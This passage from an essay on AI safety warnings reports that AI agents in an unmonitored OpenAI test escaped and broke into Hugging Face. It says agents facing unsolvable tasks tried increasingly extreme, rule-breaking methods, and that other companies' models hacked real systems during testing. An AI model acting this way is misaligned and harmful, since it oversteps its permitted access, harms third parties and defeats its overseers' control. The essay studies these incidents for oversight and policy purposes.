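Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a small part of two large workforces, and some may not have been employees. "Many" could mean most of the safety staff or a few dozen people. The sources gave no dates, test results or model names that an outsider could check. This warning is therefore weaker as evidence than the emails, which dealt with one company's monitoring at one time. It is stronger than the 2024 open letter in one respect, because the sources described what models were already doing in tests.

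One idea in the debate was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence for that, because the model mainly responsible had never been on sale. Customers and outside researchers would also never use internal models, so employees would be almost the only people able to notice a danger.

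### Which of the differences narrowed

Of the gaps between the engineering precedent and AI warnings, the lack of a known failure mode narrowed most. Before July, someone who feared that a model would escape from a test could offer arguments and small experiments. Now there is a documented case, and OpenAI's investigation identified conditions that made it more likely. None of OpenAI's models had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These tasks were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. When agents could not solve a problem by honest means, they kept trying, and some tried increasingly extreme methods.

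A tester can give a new model tasks with no solution, let it work for longer or shorter periods, and count how often it breaks the rules. This is the closest equivalent so far to Thiokol's bench test of a cold O-ring. But like the statisticians' curve, the test came from people who already knew what to look for. The two employees didn't have it when they wrote their emails, and the next incident may begin differently.

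An employee who warns about an unmonitored test can now cite precedents. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their models hacked real systems during testing, and the Times counted more than ten incidents involving OpenAI's systems. Calculating a base rate would also require the number of tests that ran without trouble, which only the companies have. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is nearly right, although the public first heard of this break-in from its victim. There is still no base rate for extinction, and a break-in with a known victim doesn't make diffuse harms easier to see.

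Experts can no longer reasonably deny that agents can break out of a test and attack a company nobody told them to attack. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". Experts now disagree about whether better monitoring and training will fix the problem, and Mills's sources were divided on this too.

Publishing evidence is still as dangerous as before. The emails were easy to publish because they described a management decision, and an attacker would have learned very little from them. The technical account was riskier, and OpenAI told the maker of the shared software about the first weakness on 6 July, seven weeks before publishing the details. The dismissals fall between these cases. If the dispute really is about model designs, employees and companies still have no agreed way to decide what an evaluator may be told.

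AI developers still need no licence after these events. The on-call staff on 27 June seem to have been free to recommend stopping the test but thought it unnecessary, so a licence that protected their right to refuse would not have helped. A rule that a named person must approve restarting a test after a security failure might have done more. On 7 July that person would have had to ask what the agents had been doing, which some of their colleagues already knew.
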